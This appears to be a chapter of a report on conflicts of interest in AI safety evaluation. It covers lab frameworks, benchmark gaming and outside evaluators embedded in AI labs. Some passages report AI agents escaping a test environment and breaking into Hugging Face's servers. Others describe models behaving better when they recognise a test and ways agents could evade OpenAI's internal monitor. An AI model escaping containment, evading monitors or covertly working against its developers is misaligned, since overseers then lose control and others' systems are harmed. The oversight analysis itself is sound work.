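The guessers became more sceptical after the disclosure, guessing about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 without disclosure. This did not make up for the extra $4 that the advisers had added. The guesses rose from about $17 to $18 and became less accurate, so the guessers earned less and the advisers earned more.

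Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Some expected the guessers to discount their advice, so they raised their estimates to compensate. Disclosure also seemed to give advisers moral permission to exaggerate, since the guessers had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies that found support for both explanations.

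Other researchers have had mixed results. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But Ismayilov and Potters (2013) summed up their experiment in their paper's title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*.

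Cain and Banker (2020) try to explain the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Some researchers argue that feedback, penalties and professional norms limit the harm from disclosure outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker reply that the experiments in which disclosure helped often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is reasonable because a reader can discount a known lie more easily than a sincere opinion with an unknown bias.

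The guessers in the coin-jar experiment learned that a bias existed but not how large it was. Disclosure is probably more useful when it gives readers a number, such as how many appraisals an owner ordered or what share of a firm's stock recommendations are buys. A statement that the client paid for the report doesn't show how large the bias is.

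## Evaluation teams inside AI labs

A polluting plant in Gujarat had to hire an outside auditor, even if it could choose a lenient one, whereas an AI lab employs most of the people who test its systems for danger. These evaluators usually own shares in the company, and their bosses are also responsible for selling the systems they test. In-house testing still has some value, since these teams produced several results in 2026 that delayed their employers or cost them money. But the labs' own rules give evaluators little power to stop a release.

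### What the tests decide

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. The results determine which safeguards the system needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified those safeguards.

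*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring OpenAI requires for training its most capable systems adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need.

Alignment assessments test for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work. Labs publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new system. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by such behaviour from "very low" to "low", having become less certain after incidents in its own cybersecurity tests.

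Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that let buyers compare systems. Labs want high scores on them, and they also advertise other test results. Anthropic's launch page *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new system formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during prerelease testing, and gives the system's price shortly afterwards.

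When a lab evaluates a system's capabilities, its wish to sell the system partly offsets its wish to avoid costly safeguards. A lab that advertises a system's skill at finding software flaws can't easily claim that the same system is bad at hacking. For alignment, however, both incentives favour concluding that the system is well behaved, because such a system is easier to sell and needs fewer safeguards.

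### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, and OpenAI's framework both leave the final decision to executives.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts | In-house testers, then an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
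| Role of the board | Receives the decision; must approve it in one situation | Can reverse the decision |
| What staff can see | At least 200 employees get the full risk report | Any employee can ask for a summary of the results |
| Where staff can report breaches | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | An internal channel under a separate policy |

Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable system. Other staff criticise the draft before the executives decide. The report and the criticism then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' systems pose similar risks anyway.

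Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a system crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review at other times and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and interprets the policy, but also receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict of duties by letting staff take complaints to another executive, who must not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the people who can receive it. Staff can report anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board gets a summary of all reports every quarter.

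OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, deeper tests or stronger safeguards. But the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, and under the framework the group can't "filibuster", which means leaders may decide without it. On paper, the group has less power than the reviewers at JPMorgan, whose approval the traders needed for their new risk model.

OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The board committee that can overrule Sam Altman, the chief executive, has at least become more independent. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, would chair it.

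The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on internal councils. When a test suggests that a system is close to a dangerous level, one or more of these councils must approve the response plan, but the framework doesn't specify which. Google does describe a useful separation in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, where a group outside the development team runs a final set of tests on data it keeps from the developers. All three companies will also have to hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026.

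### Tests that can miss an ability

Testers can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that it lacks one, because they may have failed to bring it out. If a system succeeds at a hacking task 20 percent of the time, a tester who gives it one attempt will probably see it fail, while one who gives it ten has an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the system crosses a threshold.

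Weak testing therefore makes a system look safer than it is. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as allowing several attempts or letting the system reason step by step, though it thought the effect was small. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. The company argued that this would prevent rushed work, which is reasonable, but the change also relaxed the deadline it had just missed. In its framework, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a system can do.

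Even a thorough test leaves room for judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but called the assessments behind that decision "more subjective than we would like". In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It made that judgment "with some uncertainty" and released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

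A lab can also change the consequences of a test result. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous systems so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first system under that standard. The change may have been a sensible correction, because it is very hard to stop a skilled employee from stealing a system, but bank regulators would be suspicious of a rule that was loosened a week before a launch.

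The largest change came in February 2026. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a system reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Executives now have less reason to pressure evaluators over a test, since it no longer triggers a pause, but an alarming result also has weaker consequences.

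OpenAI's handling of its Astra system is the best evidence that in-house tests can still hurt the company that runs them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts wondered whether OpenAI had already passed its own Critical threshold for hacking. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next system, might have reached that level. It paused training for about two weeks and began rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had rated any system Critical.

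A team that only told executives what they wanted to hear would probably not have produced that result. But OpenAI reached it after a public break-in made the danger hard to deny, and Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk after incidents it had already disclosed. It is harder to tell whether evaluators can deliver equally unwelcome news when nobody outside the company knows about the problem. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any system reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite only after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level.

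### Who the evaluators work for

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the two accounts largely agree that the work now sits with senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI had also moved its safety organisation back into its research division in July, and the previous head of safety left.

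There is a good argument for having evaluators work beside engineers instead of in a central risk team. Engineers may ignore a central team's written warnings, while an evaluator who works with them can get a problem fixed early. Bank regulators accepted a similar trade-off in validation, but they wanted an independent party to review the developers' work. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does that review, and the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members.

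### Shares in the company under test

Evaluators at AI labs usually receive part of their pay in shares, like other staff. The shares gain value when the company's systems sell well, so an evaluator who delays a launch may lose money.

Suppose an evaluator owns $3 million of shares and finds a flaw. Reporting it would delay the launch and lower the share price by 2 percent, which costs the evaluator $60,000. If the lab launches anyway, there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that halves the share price, an expected loss of $15,000. On these figures, the evaluator gains from staying silent unless the chance of an accident is above 4 percent. Shares do give evaluators a reason to prevent disasters, but harm to other people affects this calculation only if it lowers the share price.

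Few evaluators would reason this coldly, and many took the job because they worry about AI. They are more likely to make biased judgments in good faith, as auditors did in experiments, because the evidence on whether a system falls just short of a threshold is often ambiguous.

Anthropic's policy bars any outside organisation that formally reviews its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. The same rule applies to the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their organisation. The policy contains no similar limit for the in-house experts who draft the reports.

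According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust may not directly hold company stock, which partly separates oversight from financial interest. But a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. Chief executive Dario Amodei, one of the two people who decide on Risk Reports, is a co-founder and so has a founder's stake in the result. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens the personal motive, though a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they support.

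OpenAI also pays staff partly in equity. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, Reuters reported. A planned stock market listing makes the timing of bad news more important, because a delay just before it could affect the price at which staff can sell. Google DeepMind's staff can receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet. The value of those shares depends less on any one AI system, since Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising.

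None of the three labs appears to publish how much equity its evaluators hold or whether their bonuses depend on launches, so outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator's stake is worth one month's salary or twenty years'. Regulators have tolerated a similar link before, since the 2003 settlement over stock research let banks tie analysts' bonuses to the profits of the whole firm. But a large bank has many businesses, while a young AI company may depend heavily on its newest system.

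### Leaderboards and benchmarks

Labs can also influence the outside rankings that could correct for their bias about their own systems. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed systems and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta then promoted an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that ranked near the top. The public could download a different version, which later ranked far lower.

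If all 27 versions had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. The same thing happens when someone commissions many honest appraisals and shows the bank only the highest.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer may test several versions and that testing more versions than other developers do is not unfair to them. It also argued that the versions differ in quality, so picking the best one is not just picking the luckiest. Some of the gain from private testing is surely real, but the highest of many scores still contains some luck. LMArena could remove that luck by scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after the private testing, although labs could still tune a system to please voters.

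FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a different conflict of interest. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created it, did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score of about 25 percent. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, which it had promised verbally not to train on, but Epoch held back a set. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and conceded that it should have pushed harder to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

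When Epoch tested the public version of the same system in April 2025, the system scored about 10 percent. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power and that the two tests used different sets of problems, so the lower score doesn't mean that OpenAI broke its promise. But outsiders couldn't rule that out, and earlier disclosure would at least have let the contributors decide whether to take part.

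Other organisations that rank AI systems also depend on the labs for income. LMArena became a company in 2025 and soon began selling evaluations to AI developers. Scale AI published rankings while selling training data to the labs it ranked, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of it. No study seems to have measured whether these customers get better scores. The closest evidence comes from India, where credit rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them.

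### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let an outside group investigate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR published its findings in late August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

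The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers it accused of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

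According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

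OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information the three had shared.

Without that detail, outsiders can't judge who is right, and both sides may be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a lab has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker. OpenAI continued to work with METR and named it in November as one of the groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

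OpenAI's handling of the case is a problem whatever the facts were. The company wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. The dismissals became public about a month after METR reported on one of the company's most embarrassing failures. The researchers said the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. Staff who aren't sure what they may tell an outside evaluator are safest saying as little as possible.

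OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired two researchers for alleged leaks, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked on a safety team. He said the main official reason for his firing was a memo he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*.

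A lab can also withhold bad news without firing anyone. WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings from its economists, such as data on jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, and one of them now works at METR. The allegation concerns economic research, but the company has a similar reason to withhold unfavourable results from safety tests.

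### The labs' case for testing in-house

The labs have good reasons to do much of this testing themselves. OpenAI tries to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of a system, so it tests versions that almost never refuse a request, at the highest settings and with the best tools available. Giving outsiders such a version would create another risk. In-house staff also know how the system was trained, which helps them notice when a low score is due to a broken test.

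Outside evaluators also have little time to study each model. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 less than ten weeks after it published the system card for Fable 5.1, so an outside group that needed two months to learn how a system works would finish as the next one launched. Expertise is also scarce. In its policy, Anthropic describes public outside review as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures for it exist.

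These arguments strongly support employing evaluators in-house, but they give weaker support for paying them in shares or letting the chief executive overrule them. The surveillance staff at the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied also worked in-house, but their distance from clients seems to have made them more accurate.

Outside tests can show whether in-house results are too favourable, at least where both measure the same thing. For the September system card, METR tested how well Anthropic's new system could do AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment that the risk was low. One agreement on one question is limited evidence, but it suggests that outsiders can check some of this work without taking it over, if the lab gives them enough access.

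## Outside evaluators working inside AI labs

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, with more access than earlier outside testers had. The nonprofit METR takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce, also a nonprofit, is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI. But the labs chose all the evaluators, decide what they may see and can redact evidence from their reports.

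### Why testing moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished system, shortly before its release. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI supplied the final version, a version with its guardrails removed, and the system's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. Lawyers may need to check the post for secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff, who manage the company's image, should have to approve an independent report.

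Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished system isn't enough. A lab may use a system internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst harm could happen then. The danger also depends on how well the lab monitors its systems and responds to warnings. A system may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for deception, argues that no test of a finished system could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

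In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Its reviewers said they had assumed that Anthropic made many of its claims in good faith, and warned that the process would not work if a developer tried to game it.

The labs had already tried short visits. In a three-week exercise, a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research into its offices after the Hugging Face break-in.

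In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators embedded in the company. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its systems. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison makes embedded evaluators seem more independent than they are, because they work at the lab's invitation, whereas a bank can't choose or remove its supervisors.

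### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun work. Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment, office space and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff have. METR publishes its own results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company has no veto over these results, but it can require METR to redact non-public information.

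Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them. Some of it could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses. An outside evaluator can see that information and report conclusions based on it. Anthropic says its outside evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

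METR seems to meet the financial part of that test. Its money comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction. It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it doesn't depend on fees from labs.

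METR does, however, accept substantial free use of the labs' AI systems for its research, engineering and evaluations, some of which it would presumably have to pay for otherwise. It depends even more on the labs granting it access at all. An evaluator who embarrasses a lab may not be let back in, even if the lab pays nothing for the evaluation, just as an appraiser who reports too many low values may get fewer orders.

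Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

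The worry about friendship is reasonable, since the experiments on auditors suggest that people often don't notice their own bias. That doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on at least one important question. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a system.

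### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, involves far more money. When the two companies announced it in September 2026, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year from each, and $200 million is nearly three times what METR raised in its six months of fundraising.

Anthropic acknowledged that funding from another source would be better. The arrangement is close to "issuer pays", except that Accenture, the evaluator, also puts in its own money. That doesn't make Accenture more independent, because a firm that invests $1 billion normally expects to earn it back, and AI companies are the obvious customers for evaluations.

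Accenture also had a commercial stake in Anthropic's success before it became an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to sell services built around Claude, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture's consultants therefore earn money when large companies decide that Claude is safe enough to use. The Indian rating agencies that sold other services had a similar conflict.

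Accenture announced a similar deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, a week before its deal with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Working with both makes Accenture less dependent on either, but it also gives the firm a reason to avoid findings that make businesses wary of AI in general.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), which would rule out this kind of arrangement. The letter would bar an embedded evaluator from having "other significant commercial business" with the lab, and bar labs from owning or governing an evaluator or making any reward depend on its findings. The signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that also evaluates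 Anthropic's systems. They signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations would gain if the rule kept consulting firms out. The rule is still sensible, and credit rating agencies would have been more reliable under it.

Accenture's size is an advantage, because six people can't examine everything a lab does and few nonprofits could supply hundreds of staff. The same money would be much less likely to bias the work if it went through a fund that neither company controlled.

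### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators on 16 November and gave each a different subject.

Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's systems covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations have worked together before, including on tests of OpenAI's methods for training models not to behave this way. Apollo therefore knows the subject well, but it may have to judge methods that it helped develop or test.

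METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a system learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the system, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

Transluce will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. This is close to what a bank's model validators do, since Transluce will check the tests as well as the AI systems.

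Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI systems, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator's owners may judge a lab differently if they could profit from selling the company to it later.

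The table compares three of the arrangements for which the evaluators or labs have described the terms in most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected systems, training data, test results and researchers | A handful of systems, selected tests and many transcripts |
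| What it publishes | Its own risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only systems |
| What the lab can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

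Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. These are costs of doing the test at OpenAI, so they give Transluce little reason to favour the company. The prospect of another contract may be a stronger incentive. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce could lose that work if its first report is unfavourable to OpenAI.

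OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods (waits before someone moves between an evaluator and a company it evaluates). Such moves matter because the field is small, and at least one former OpenAI employee already works at METR. Credit rating analysts have inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest and security risks. This screening is useful, but it gives the company under review a say in which people review it.

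### Less access than Altman promised

Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI's internal systems, but the pilots provide much less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

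Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to speak with employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

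Employees are unlikely to raise complaints under those conditions. OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers weeks earlier. Its approval rule may help staff by making clear who can speak safely, but it also makes the risk of speaking more obvious to everyone else.

Von Arx also complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This may be the most important gap for detecting pressure on the company's own testers. Much of what outsiders know about pressure at S&P, Moody's and JPMorgan comes from internal messages that investigators obtained later. An evaluator who can see only systems, data and transcripts can find a dangerous behaviour that the lab missed, but will have much more trouble finding out that someone pressured the staff who should have reported it.

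OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and systems, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims.

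Both accounts can be true. METR doesn't need everyone's messages to search a training run for misbehaviour, and in six weeks evaluators can often answer a narrow question better than a broad one. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced the company to start. He still concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI didn't mention that pledge in its announcement and presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. The company would have avoided much of the criticism if it had described the programme as a limited trial from the start.

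### Who controls the findings

All of these evaluators write their own conclusions, which is an improvement on METR's June test, when OpenAI's staff had to approve the post. The labs now mainly control which evidence the evaluators can publish.

At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or joking, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate and embarrassing remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something is missing but not how bad it is. This kind of disclosure did little good in the coin-jar experiments.

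Transluce faces a more serious restriction. It will study at least one system that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that system. Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluation is that the danger often appears before release, and the public won't see those results. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. That is better protection than S&P's surveillance staff had, because executives can't keep the findings from the board, but it depends on the committee being willing to act.

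OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Computer security researchers commonly follow the same practice, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Delaying publication works less well when the finding isn't a flaw to patch, such as a conclusion that the company's own tests are too weak. Labs now release systems so often that, after a delay of a few months, the report could describe a system that customers no longer use.

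The labs have good reason to worry about security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI systems in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that holds secrets from several labs is an attractive target. Requiring evaluators to use the lab's equipment reduces that risk without affecting what they can conclude.

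Protecting secrets from competitors is also legitimate, but the company has an interest in defining them broadly. The open letter's signatories accept redactions for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but want labs to make them only where a critical interest is at stake and within a time limit. By comparison, Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of any non-public information, which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator would be there to see.

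### What evaluators have reported so far

Separation is supposed to let outsiders find important problems that the company then fixes, and the clearest example from inside OpenAI came before the November pilots. On 22 October METR published the findings of a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several ways an agent could avoid detection. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI wrote that month in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run for systems at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

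On 5 November, METR published two reports on its work at Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what the company had written about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's systems as of 15 July was low, but thought those systems had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is mild, and METR didn't claim to be certain, but a lab's executives would prefer to make this kind of judgment in their own favour.

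The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

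The safety reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing it could help less careful developers do the same. Anthropic would also lose its lead, so it has a commercial reason to redact as well. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have redacted as much if the evidence had been more flattering.

METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. An outside second opinion would be most useful on ambiguous evidence like this, which leaves the most room for bias.

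Readers who see METR's conclusion without the evidence are in much the same position as bond investors who saw a credit rating but not the loans behind it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but readers still have to rely on METR's independence and skill because they can't repeat its work. According to NPR, the report still raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

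Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general objection in its title. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has a stake, since it is in early talks to become an evaluator at Anthropic, but the financial cases support her because JPMorgan's model reviewers and Gujarat's pollution auditors both had plenty of access.

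The labs don't yet have an equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks. OpenAI gave its four evaluators mostly different questions, so two of them will rarely answer the same one independently. The open letter's signatories want labs to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. That would also make it harder for a lab to benefit from choosing a lenient evaluator.

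The November pilots have not produced findings yet. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to begin in early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs into 2027.

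## Laws and proposals on who picks and pays AI evaluators

No state law yet requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to hire outside evaluators. Illinois will require it from 2028, and the six companies that signed a White House accord have promised to do it sooner. But under the accord and most of the new laws, the developer would still pick and pay its own evaluator. Several proposals would reduce or end the developer's role in choosing and paying its evaluator, but most have weaknesses that financial regulators have already encountered.

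### The White House accord

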